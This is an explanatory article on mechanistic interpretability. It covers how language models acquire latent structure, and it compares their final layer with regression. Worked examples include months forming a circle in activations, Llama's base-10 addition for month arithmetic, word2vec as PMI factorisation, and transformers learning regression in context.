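# Interpreting the latent structure learned by large language models

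## What is meant by the latent structure of a language model?

A large language model, such as those in the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, is a neural network that predicts how a given text continues. Its developers design the training process and choose the text, but they do not design the abilities that result. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), developers do not need to understand the mechanisms behind those abilities, and almost never do. The latent structure of a model is the organisation it acquires in training, both of unobserved quantities that explain how words vary together and of the computations it performs on those quantities. The term comes from statistics, where the idea is much older and simpler.

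### Latent variables

A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that explains why several observed quantities vary together. Suppose 1,000 students sit tests in vocabulary, arithmetic and map reading, and those who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. The English psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that a single general ability lies behind patterns of this sort. In symbols, a student's standardised score on test i is

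xᵢ = λᵢg + eᵢ

where g is the student's ability, λᵢ (the "loading") is how strongly test i depends on it, and eᵢ is everything peculiar to that test on that day. If the errors are independent of one another and of g, and g has a variance of 1, then the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 give correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. The researcher sees only the correlations and works backwards: 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 is 0.64, and the square root of that is 0.8, the loading of the first test. Among students of equal ability the correlations vanish, which is the sense in which ability "explains" them.

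The three tests in this example give only three correlations, and the model has three loadings to fit them, so a good fit is hardly evidence that students have one general ability. The scale of g is also arbitrary, since doubling g and halving every loading changes no predicted score.

In text, the observed quantities are words, and one plausible latent variable is the time of year. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that "ski" appears near "December" more often than near "August", while "beach" does the opposite. Nobody labels sentences with their season before training a model on them, but the season still accounts for a good part of which words appear together, so a model that represents it will predict text better.

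### One sentence through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network built from a stack of similar layers. A model given the text "Two months after November comes" should predict "January" next. The sizes below are for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model that Karkada and colleagues examined.

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 256,000 entries. A common word is usually a single token, but other strings are split into several. Gemma 2 2B, for example, splits a year such as 1776 into its digits. We assume that our text makes five tokens, one per word. For each token, the model looks up a row in a large table. This row is a list of 2,304 numbers called the embedding vector.

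That vector is the starting point of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, each with an attention step and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) step. Each step computes something from the stream and adds the result to it. No step replaces the vector, so a much later layer can still use information that an early layer added.

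Attention moves information between positions. At "comes", an attention head computes a query vector from the residual stream and compares it with a key vector at every position up to that point. It turns the match scores into positive weights that sum to one, uses them to average vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at "comes". This is how information from "two" and "November" can both reach the position where the model must answer. No position can draw on later ones, because the model is learning to predict the later tokens.

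The MLP treats each position separately. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, give the formula for Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with about eight billion weights:

MLP(h) = (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h) W_down

Here h is the residual-stream vector, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. Each neuron corresponds to one entry in those lists and has three vectors, called "gate", "up" and "down". The neuron computes how far h points along its gate vector and along its up vector, applies SiLU to the gate result, and multiplies the two numbers. It then scales its down vector by the product and adds the result to the stream.

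After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector at "comes" into 256,000 scores, one for each possible next token. These are the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zₖ is the logit of token k and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only differences between logits matter. A token whose logit is one higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

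During training the next token is known, and the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If the next token is "January", the loss is 0.69 when the model gave it a probability of one half and 4.6 when the model gave it one in a hundred. The training algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over a very large amount of text. The weights are the numbers in the model's matrices, and they are fixed once training ends. The activations are the vectors the model computes at each layer and position, and they are different for every text.

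This procedure pushes a model to represent the calendar only indirectly. As Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a model learns to tell two kinds of input apart if the distinction helps it predict the next token, and not otherwise. They also point out that the training task reveals little about how a model performs it. A model could in principle get "January" from a memorised phrase, a stored table of month sums or something like arithmetic, and the loss would be the same.

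### Three things called structure

Researchers use the word "structure" for regularities in the text, the arrangement of activations inside the model, and the computation that the weights carry out. Evidence for one can be mistaken for evidence for another. The months of the year are a useful example because researchers have measured all three kinds of structure for them, and the three differ.

Karkada and colleagues found that how often two months appear near each other in text, relative to chance, depends almost entirely on the interval between them. For example, January and February appear together about as often, relative to chance, as November and December. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured the pattern again in 17 million tokens of Wikipedia. When they replaced each pair's figure with the average for its interval,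 the averages still accounted for 87% of the variation between pairs. This pattern is a property of the Wikipedia text and doesn't depend on any language model.

Many models trained on such text place the months in order around a circle in activation space (the mathematics of word co-occurrence explains why), but the text does not guarantee this arrangement. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress a list of the words in a Wikipedia passage into a shorter list of numbers and then reconstruct it. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a compressed list of 1,000 numbers, the months formed a circle. As the researchers lengthened the compressed list, the month vectors moved towards right angles with one another and the circle disappeared. The text was the same, but with more numbers available, there was less need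 for related words to share them.

These networks are not language models, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often. Researchers have found a similar result in language models, with numbers instead of months. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, on the same ten billion tokens. A linear classifier could usually recover a number's last digit from the transformer's embedding of that number, but it did no better than guessing with the LSTM's embedding.

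A circle in the activations also does not prove that the data had a circular pattern. Prieto and colleagues trained networks on addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, using data in which no pair of numbers appeared together more often than any other. A circle still formed in the activations because the task required one.

Finding an orderly arrangement inside a model does not show that the model can compute with it. The plainest example is a word embedding, a table that assigns each word one fixed vector based on co-occurrence counts. The table computes nothing, yet Karkada and colleagues found the circle of months there too. A full language model can also have the circle and fail at arithmetic with months. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the months in order around a circle inside GPT-2, which OpenAI released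 in 2019. They then tested models on 144 problems of the form "four months from January is". GPT-2 got 10 right, slightly fewer than the 12 or so expected from random guessing. Llama 3 8B, which also has the circle, got 143.

Engels and colleagues found that the circle affects Llama's answers to these problems. When they replaced the point for one weekday or month with the point for another and set the rest of the activation to its average, the model's output shifted towards the answer for the substitute. Feucht and colleagues studied the next step in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B and found that the model uses ordinary base-10 addition rather than moving around the circle. To find the month six months after August, it adds six and eight to get 14, then converts 14 into February.

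Their main evidence comes from copying activations between prompts. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from the August question into a plain addition prompt, the model tended to output 14. Across all such month questions, this produced the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers like 114 in place of 14, and never produced a month. Copying in the other direction, from "6+8=" into a month question, led the model to answer February. The order of the layers also fits, since the sum appears at the last token at layer 18, while they could not reliably find a circle of months there until layers 22 to 25.

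The two studies are compatible. Engels and colleagues intervened at the token that names the month, where the circle represents which month the question is about. Their intervention changes one input to the sum but does not show how the model computes the sum. Feucht and colleagues studied one model and only forward-counting questions, and they do not explain how the model converts 14 to February. Still, a researcher who had seen only the circle would probably have guessed the wrong algorithm.

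Neuroscientists know this difficulty. *Representation biases* (2025) notes that some of them came to reject "representation" altogether as a way of understanding neural activity. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) instead distinguishes information that a system merely represents from information that its later computations use. It gives the example of human vision, where researchers can decode the category of an object a person sees from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how the person will categorise it.

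### What a researcher can look at

What researchers can learn about these questions depends on what they can access. Every user can see a model's outputs, the text it produces in response to the user's prompts. Some services also return logits, or probabilities computed from them, which show how close other tokens came to being chosen. When a developer publishes the weights, the fixed numbers that the model computes with, researchers can run the model themselves and record its activations, which show what it has computed at each layer and position for a particular text. They can also intervene, changing an activation in the middle of a computation to see what the output depends on. The training data, which developers release less often, shows which regularities the model could have learned.

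Researchers can also experiment on the training data if they have the resources to train a model from scratch. Fu and colleagues replaced every number in their text with one drawn at random according to the overall frequencies, and trained the transformer again. A classifier could no longer recover last digits from the embeddings. This shows that the arrangement depends on the contexts in which numbers appear, which examining the trained model alone would not have established as directly.

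The example of the months shows why the choice of evidence matters. Nothing in GPT-2's outputs indicates that it represents the months in a circle. Feucht and colleagues had to use interventions to find Llama's base-10 addition, because the activations at the month token show no sign of it.

The weights and the input text together determine everything the model computes, but the weights are hard to interpret. There are so many that reading through Llama-3.1-8B at one weight per second would take about 250 years. A bigger problem is that each weight connects two unlabelled coordinates, whereas a regression coefficient belongs to a column that somebody labelled. A weight's value may not mean much either, because doubling every number in a neuron's "up" vector and halving every number in its "down" vector leaves the model's behavior unchanged, just as one can double g and halve the loadings.

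The components engineers use to build a network generally do not match the units in which it stores what it learned. Sharkey and colleagues review attempts to interpret networks neuron by neuron and report that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, as do attention heads.

Some weights can be interpreted once other evidence has shown where to look. Feucht and colleagues first used interventions to find the directions in the residual stream that carry the sum, then searched layer 18 for neurons whose "down" vectors point in those directions. They found 28, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. Switching those off cut the model's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other neurons left it at 86%. Two of the 28 track whether the sum is odd or even.

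## How does a language model differ from a regression?

A regression predicts one quantity from other quantities that a researcher has chosen and named. A language model predicts the next token, and the last step of that prediction is itself a regression, but the model constructs its own predictors during training and nobody names them.

### What a regression coefficient means

Linear regression predicts an outcome y from, say, two predictors:

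ŷ = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

Let y be the price of a house in thousands of dollars, x₁ its floor area in square metres and x₂ its number of rooms. If b₁ is 3, the regression predicts that a house costs $3,000 more than one with the same number of rooms and one square metre less floor. The condition about rooms is part of what the coefficient means. If the researcher leaves rooms out, b₁ will probably change, because larger houses tend to have more rooms and b₁ will then reflect differences in both floor area and number of rooms.

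Ordinary least squares chooses the coefficients that make the sum of squared prediction errors as small as possible. If the matrix X has one row per house and one column per predictor, the solution is

b = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

The coefficients become unreliable when the predictors are collinear, meaning strongly correlated. If larger houses nearly always have more rooms, few houses differ in only size or only number of rooms, so b₁ and b₂ are hard to estimate separately. With two predictors whose correlation is r, the variance of each estimated coefficient is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. For r = 0.99 that is about 50, so the standard errors are about seven times as large. The predictions may still be good, since an overestimate of b₁ usually comes with an underestimate of b₂.

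When a regression has more predictors than observations, XᵀX has no inverse and infinitely many sets of coefficients fit equally well. This became a practical problem once genome sequencing and similar technologies produced thousands or millions of features per sample (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, *High-Dimensional Statistics*, 2026). Statisticians responded by assuming that the coefficients have some structure, such as only a few being nonzero.

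Even a precise coefficient describes a difference between houses. It does not by itself predict what an owner would gain by building an extension.

Logistic regression handles outcomes that are yes or no. It predicts the logarithm of the odds:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

A coefficient of 0.69 now means that one more unit of x₁ doubles the odds of "yes", whatever the value of x₂. Multinomial logistic regression extends this to more than two possible outcomes. Each outcome k gets its own list of coefficients wₖ and its own score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

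### The last step of a language model

A language model's final step has the same form:

p(next token = k) = softmax(W h(x))ₖ

Here x is the text so far, h(x) is the last residual-stream vector, and W is the unembedding matrix, whose rows are the coefficient lists wₖ. Gemma 2 2B ends in a multinomial logistic regression with 2,304 predictors, 256,000 outcomes and about 590 million coefficients, except that it also damps very large logits.

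Fitting only W, with the rest of the model frozen, is an ordinary regression. Lavie, Levi and Kahn explain in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) that such problems are convex, so gradient methods cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Training a language model also fits h, which makes the loss non-convex.

When h is learned, the coefficients also cannot be interpreted in the usual way, because the entries of h(x) have no labels. The entries are not unique either, since replacing h with Ah and W with WA⁻¹, for any invertible matrix A, leaves every prediction the same. A researcher can try to label them with a probe, which is another regression, from activations to a quantity the researcher chooses.

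### What learned predictors make possible

Suppose four film reviews read "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad". Let x₁ be 1 if the review contains "not", let x₂ be 1 if it contains "bad" instead of "good", and let y be 1 if the review is negative.

| Review | x₁ | x₂ | y | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not good | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
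| bad | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| not bad | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

This pattern is the exclusive-or, in which y is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. Half of the reviews with "not" are negative, and so are half of those without it, and the same is true of "bad". Least squares therefore sets both slopes to zero and gives ŷ = 0.5 for every review. Its R², the share of the variation in y that the regression accounts for, is zero, although the two words determine y completely.

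A small neural network solves the problem with the function ReLU(z), which is z when z is positive and zero otherwise:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The last two columns of the table show that the formula is exact. For "not bad", it gives 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. The formula is still a linear regression, with coefficients 1 and −2, but it has two new predictors. The first is the number of the two words that are present, and the second is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise.

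A statistician could get the same result by adding a column for the product of the two inputs, called an interaction, because y = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. One coefficient cannot capture the effect of "not", because that effect is 1 − 2x₂, which is +1 next to "good" and −1 next to "bad".

It is hard to know which interactions to include in a regression. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens has about 33 billion pairs, even ignoring word order, distance and groups of three. A neural network instead constructs whatever combinations reduce its loss. The two new quantities in this example are easy to describe in words, but those in a network with billions of weights may not be. Several quite different networks also compute exclusive-or equally well.

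### Fixed and learned features

A researcher could still try to make do with a fixed list of features by making it long enough, adding every product of two or three columns, or thousands of random functions of the inputs, and then running a linear regression on all of them. Kernel methods work this way with very long or even infinite lists, replacing the list with a formula for how similar two inputs are.

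Some neural networks are equivalent to kernel methods. If a network is very wide and training barely moves its weights θ from their random starting values θ₀, a first-order approximation describes its output well throughout training:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

This is a linear regression whose coefficients are the changes in the weights. Its predictors are the entries of ∇f(x; θ₀), which measure how sensitive the untrained network's output is to each weight and stay fixed throughout training. Researchers call training with fixed predictors "lazy". In "rich" training, also called feature learning, the internal representations change to suit the task. Lavie and colleagues note that practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit, depending on their width, learning rate and initial weights.

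Language models clearly learn some features. Randomising the numbers in the training text made a difference to Fu and colleagues' transformer. It would have made little difference if the embeddings had stayed close to their random starting values.

In *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, Barzilai (2026) proved that learned features can offer something that no fixed list could. The proof concerns a family of yes-or-no rules about strings of bits. Each string has m blocks of m² bits each. A rule sets conditions for each block, such as "bits 1 and 3 are both 1", and the answer is yes if at least one block meets all of its conditions.

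Earlier work had shown that a fixed list of features needs at least 2^(cm) entries, for some constant c greater than zero, if every rule in this family is to match the sign of some weighted sum of the features on every input. Barzilai showed that a two-layer ReLU network can learn any rule in the family, to any chosen expected error below one quarter, in time that grows roughly as exp(m^(2/3)), ignoring logarithmic factors. For large m, this is much less time than writing down the fixed features would take. The result holds for every distribution of inputs, whereas previous proofs of such an advantage assumed a particular one.

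The training algorithm takes a single gradient step on the hidden layer, then freezes that layer and fits only the output weights with a logistic loss. So the second stage is a logistic regression, and the whole advantage comes from one step of feature learning.

The theorem covers only one artificial family of rules, and the network's wiring suits that family, with separate neurons for each block. The algorithm also adds noise to the hidden layer during the first step, and nobody trains language models in two stages like this. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the fixed features must represent every rule exactly while the network may make some errors. The theorem does rule out the general claim that a network trained by gradient descent can never do better than a regression on some fixed list of features of comparable size, but it doesn't show how large the advantage is for text.

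### How well simple statistics imitate a language model

A regression on a few named variables can predict a language model's behavior quite well, even though the model's learned features are so flexible. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined 1,418 snapshots of models at different points in training. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion weights, and some were not transformers. Each regression predicted the log-probability that a model gave to the actual next word, for about 78,000 words in sentences that were not in the training data.

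They used three predictors:

- the word's frequency
- its 5-gram probability, which measures how often the word follows the previous four words in a large body of text (with shorter sequences as a fallback)
- the similarity in meaning between the word and the words before it, which they calculated from word embeddings

The fit was best early in training, when R² peaked at between 0.86 and 0.98 depending on the model. It then fell, but after the first few steps it never dropped below 0.5, even in the largest models. The fit was almost the same on words held out from the regression.

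The predictors are correlated, so the warnings about collinearity apply. One version of the similarity measure has a correlation of up to 0.69 with word frequency, which may explain part of its raw correlation with the models' predictions. Michaelov and colleagues therefore put all three variables in one regression. A correlation of 0.69 alone raises the standard errors by only about 40%, which hardly matters with 78,000 words.

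The coefficients change in a consistent order. The frequency coefficient rises first, so the models initially learn which words are common. The frequency coefficient then falls as the 5-gram coefficient rises, and later both level off. The similarity coefficient appears early and remains.

The fit peaks at 0.98 when the models have learned little beyond word frequency, so the peak is not a good measure of how simple language models are. The fit later falls furthest in the largest Pythia models (the family goes up to 12 billion weights), by which point they already do better than smaller ones on standard benchmarks. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the larger models are by then responding to more complex cues. Today's leading models are far larger and more capable than any in the study, so we can't assume that their fit would stay at or above 0.5.

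An earlier study, *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024), allowed more complicated rules. Each rule keeps, drops or ignores the identity of each of up to seven preceding tokens, then counts what followed matching passages in the training data. For each prediction by a transformer, Nguyen selected the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's. The selected rule and the transformer had the same top choice for 79% of predictions on a set of simple children's stories and 68% on Wikipedia.

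These figures depend heavily on choosing the rule after seeing the transformer's answer. A single rule that always used the longest matching passage agreed with the transformer only 57% of the time on the children's stories. Nguyen describes the approximation as "descriptive" rather than "explanatory" because the method can't predict which rule will fit.

### Why a good fit does not reveal the mechanism

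A regression can fit a model's outputs well and still misdescribe the model, as the film reviews show. Suppose a model classifies all four kinds of review correctly, and we test it on a large collection in which half the reviews contain "good", half contain "bad", and 2% of each half also contain "not". A linear regression that predicts the model's answers from the presence of "good" and "not" has an R² of 0.92. The word "not" reverses the model's answer every time it appears, but its coefficient is zero, so a researcher might conclude that the model ignores it.

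The R² is high because negation is rare in this collection. If half the reviews contained "not", the same regression on the same model would have an R² of zero. So the fit depends on the test sentences as well as on the model, and even a small amount of unexplained variance can be due to an entire ability, such as handling negation, that the regression misses.

A second problem would remain even with more varied test sentences. Word frequency, 5-gram probability and similarity all help predict text, so the probabilities from any system that predicts text well will correlate with them. The regression's only data about the model is its probability for "February", which may be the same whether the model memorised the answer or added up the months.

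Language models may well contain mechanisms that count word sequences. Michaelov and colleagues cite several studies that found such mechanisms by looking inside the models. The correlation with 5-gram probabilities would not have been enough to show that they exist.

### Regression inside a prompt

A regression can be a model's last step or a researcher's description of the model, but some transformers also carry out something like a regression on data in their prompt. This is a case of in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights.

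In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights only on regression problems. Each prompt contained inputs xᵢ, each a list of 20 random numbers, and their outputs yᵢ = w·xᵢ. The list of coefficients w was new in every prompt, and the transformer had to predict the output for a further input.

With 20 examples, least squares can solve for w exactly. The transformer's normalised squared error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40. It could not have achieved this by reusing a similar w from training, because the best match among the 32 million used in training would have given an error of about 0.2. The transformer has to estimate w from the prompt, within its activations, whereas the coefficients in the unembedding matrix are stored in the weights.

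Attention is well suited to part of this calculation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains the connection with gradient descent, which fits a regression by improving the coefficients a little at a time. Starting from w = 0, one step of size η gives w = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a new input x is then

ŷ = η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

An attention head without the usual softmax can compute this sum if its match scores are xᵢ · x and the vectors it adds up carry yᵢ. More layers can take more steps. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) proves that training a simplified transformer does produce a network that learns linear functions from its prompt.

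Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, tested whether trained transformers rediscover least squares, the textbook regression method, and found evidence that they do not. They trained a transformer only on inputs from a 10-dimensional subspace of a 20-dimensional space. It did well on new problems from that subspace but badly on inputs at right angles to it, whereas least squares works equally well on both. The transformer's errors also did not match those expected if it were applying least squares to the part of each input that lay in the training subspace and ignoring the rest.

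Hill and colleagues' second argument is that, even on familiar inputs, least squares was several orders of magnitude more accurate than the transformer once there were enough examples. I find this argument weaker because a transformer could follow the right procedure and still do the arithmetic imprecisely. Liu, Grogan and colleagues, in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, found that transformers have trouble learning even to multiply two lists of numbers precisely.

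The way a transformer learns to use its prompt also depends on how varied its training data were. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, studied this with artificial documents, each made of words drawn at random from one of D topics. A model can memorise the topics and work out which one a document belongs to, or it can count the words in the prompt. With a vocabulary of K words, the best counting rule gives a word that appears c times in a prompt of t words a probability of (c + 1)/(t + K).

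A small transformer trained on 32 topics memorised them, and on a new topic it did worse than if it had treated all words as equally likely. When trained on 8,192 topics, it counted words instead, which worked for both old and new topics. With an intermediate number of topics, it first learned to count, but with more training data it switched to using memorised topics and got worse on new ones. Its performance on familiar topics kept improving, so tests on those topics alone would have missed the decline.

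Transformers may also learn procedures other than gradient descent for regression. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) reports that gradient descent needs four steps to match a small transformer on problems with one predictor. That transformer seems too small to run four steps under the best-known construction, which suggests that it uses a direct formula instead.

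In-context regression has become a practical tool. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (*Nature*, 2025) describes TabPFN, a transformer for tables of data. Its developers train it on a huge number of artificial tables, and it can then make predictions for a new table without any change to its weights. According to *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), models of this kind now often beat the previous standard method, boosted decision trees, on small and medium-sized tables.

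None of these transformers learned from ordinary text, so they are weak evidence about what a language model does with examples in a prompt. To get closer to ordinary text, Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, trained transformers on strings from artificial languages, with a new language in every prompt. The transformers developed attention heads that look for earlier occurrences of the last few tokens and use what came next. When the researchers built such heads into language models with 340 million weights, the models' perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on ordinary text improved by up to 6.7%.

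## How does structure in text become geometry inside a model?

Word embeddings give each word one fixed vector, and researchers can calculate how these vectors are arranged from word counts alone. The calculation explains why the vectors for the months form a circle, and it predicts several other shapes. Large language models often contain the same shapes, although the proofs do not cover these models.

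### Counting words that appear together

Two words co-occur when they appear close together, say within 16 words of each other. Let Pᵢ be the share of a text that consists of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the share of all nearby pairs that consist of i and j. If writers scattered words at random, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures the departure from chance:

PMI(i, j) = log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

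If "ski" and "December" co-occur three times as often as chance predicts, their PMI is log 3, or about 1.1. Words that co-occur at the chance rate have a PMI of zero, and words that co-occur less often have a negative PMI. Dividing by the individual frequencies corrects for words like "the", which appear near almost everything.

Word2vec, an embedding method from 2013, learns word vectors without computing PMI. It learns to tell real pairs of nearby words from fake pairs, in which a random word replaces the second, with k fake pairs for every real one. Each word i has a vector wᵢ and another vector cᵢ for its role as a neighbour. The model's log-odds that the pair i, j is real are the dot product wᵢ · cⱼ.

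This is a logistic regression in which training sets both the predictors and the coefficients. Real pairs of i and j turn up in proportion to Pᵢⱼ and fake ones in proportion to kPᵢPⱼ, so the correct odds are Pᵢⱼ / kPᵢPⱼ. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that the best vectors therefore satisfy

wᵢ · cⱼ = PMI(i, j) − log k

Word2vec thus stores a table of PMI values in the dot products of its vectors, but the values are exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions to fit every entry. Real embeddings use a few hundred dimensions for a vocabulary of many thousands of words, so they can only approximate the table. Levy and Goldberg's formula does not determine which approximation word2vec learns.

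The least-squares approximation of the table of pointwise mutual information (PMI) does not reproduce what word2vec learns. The PMI of a pair of words that never occurs is minus infinity, so the rarest pairs dominate the fit. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, tested 200-dimensional embeddings on analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?". Word2vec got 68.0% right, and least squares on the PMI table got 8.4%.

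They found a better answer by simplifying word2vec's loss function first and then solving the simplified problem exactly. They kept only the first terms of the loss's Taylor series and gave each word one vector instead of two. With a suitable weighting of the pairs, training then makes the dot products wᵢ · wⱼ match, as closely as possible in squared error, the table

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

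For pairs near the chance rate, M is almost the same as PMI. For "ski" and "December", M is 1 and PMI is 1.1. But M never falls below −2, so pairs that never occur together no longer dominate. Embeddings calculated directly from M got 66.3% of the analogies right.

The best vectors come from the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector v is a list of numbers, one for each word, that M merely multiplies by a constant λ, its eigenvalue: Mv = λv. If we scale each eigenvector to length 1 and put the largest eigenvalues first, the vector for word i is

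wᵢ = (√λ₁ v₁(i), √λ₂ v₂(i), …, √λ_d v_d(i))

where d is the number of dimensions. Any rotation of these vectors fits equally well. Training from small starting values learns the eigenvectors roughly one at a time, beginning with the largest eigenvalue. On Wikipedia, the first three correspond to biography, government and geography, while the hundredth has no obvious meaning.

### Four seasons on a circle

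Suppose that M has these values for the four seasons (the numbers are made up):

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Spring | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Summer | −0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |

Each season has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.2 with its neighbours and −0.6 with the opposite season. Only the interval between two seasons matters, so each row is the previous row moved one place to the right. The table has four eigenvectors:

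| Winter, spring, summer, autumn | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.8 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1.6 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1.6 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 |

We can check that (1, 0, −1, 0) is an eigenvector by multiplying it by the winter row, which gives 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, and by the spring row, which gives 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. It is a cosine wave with one cycle per year, sampled once per season, and (0, 1, 0, −1) is the matching sine wave.

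Both have length √2, so their nonzero entries become ±√1.6/√2, or about ±0.89, in the embedding. Winter is at (0.89, 0), spring at (0, 0.89), summer at (−0.89, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.89). The eigenvector (1, 1, 1, 1) adds a third coordinate of 0.45 to every season. Subtracting the average vector, or centring, removes this coordinate and leaves the seasons in order around a circle of radius 0.89. Without centring, the dot products reproduce the table. For example, the dot product of winter and summer is −0.8 from the circle plus 0.2 from the shared coordinate, or −0.6.

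Sine and cosine waves are eigenvectors of any table that treats every position on a loop alike, whatever numbers it contains, because multiplying a wave by the table changes the wave's height but not its frequency.

The similarity values determine which waves have the largest eigenvalues. If neighbouring seasons had a similarity of −0.6 and opposite seasons 0.2, the largest eigenvalue would be 2.4, for (1, −1, 1, −1). The main direction would separate winter and summer from spring and autumn, and the circle would be a weaker pattern, with an eigenvalue of 0.8. A prominent circle in the right order therefore requires both the symmetry and a smooth decline in similarity with distance.

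### Months, years and maps

In their 2026 study of the months, Karkada and colleagues proved the general version of this result and worked out the shapes it implies. They found that the similarity of two months on Wikipedia falls roughly exponentially with the interval between them. In that case the wave with n cycles per year has a height proportional to

1 / √(1 + σ²π²n²)

where σ measures how slowly similarity falls. The slowest wave is the highest, so a plot of the first two principal components (the directions in which the vectors vary most) shows a circle. The wave with two cycles per year bends the circle up and down twice, into the shape of a Pringles crisp. Both Wikipedia word embeddings and the activations of Gemma 2 2B match the predicted geometry well.

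Years do not wrap around, so 1700 and 2020 are far apart. The eigenvectors are still waves, but they no longer fit a whole number of cycles into the range. The first components trace an open curve, and the later ones add ripples to it. In the Wikipedia embeddings this curve has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles describe those years. This breaks the theory's assumption that all years are alike in the text.

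For places, the relevant distance is the distance on a map. Karkada and colleagues tested this on the 48 contiguous US states. They calculated the eigenvectors numerically because the states are unevenly spaced, using a table based only on distance. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the country, as do the leading components of Wikipedia embeddings and Gemma's activations. The researchers had to set aside Gemma's largest component, which reflected whether a state's name has two tokens.

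These results also explain why a linear regression can predict a year or a latitude from vectors that lie on a curved surface. The regression can add up waves of different frequencies, and a sum of enough waves approximates a straight line. Karkada and colleagues proved that, with r components, the squared error of the best regression shrinks at least as fast as 1/r for times and 1/√r for places. Halving the guaranteed squared error for places can therefore take four times as many components. So a regression that predicts latitude well does not show that the model has a separate direction for latitude.

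### Removing the months from the counts

The circle can form even without information about how often pairs of months appear together. Karkada and colleagues changed the table of counts for 25,000 words so that every pair of months appeared to co-occur exactly at the chance rate, which made the corresponding entries of M zero. When they calculated embeddings with 1,000 dimensions from the altered table, the months still formed a circle in the right order. The dot products between the months came close to the values that had been in the table before the change. They left "May" out of this analysis because it is also a verb.

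The explanation is that many other words depend on the season. December and January both appear often near "ski" and rarely near "beach", so they get similar vectors even if they never appear together. Karkada and colleagues describe this with a latent variable t, the time of year. Each seasonal word i has a peak time tᵢ, and its probability is

P(i | t) = P(i) [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

where g is highest at zero and falls on both sides. If the season is the only thing that links two words, averaging over the year gives

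P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

where K depends only on the interval between the two peaks. This is the same reasoning as Spearman's, with the season in place of general ability. The symmetry is now a consequence of the latent variable, and it holds for "ski" and "beach" as well as for the months.

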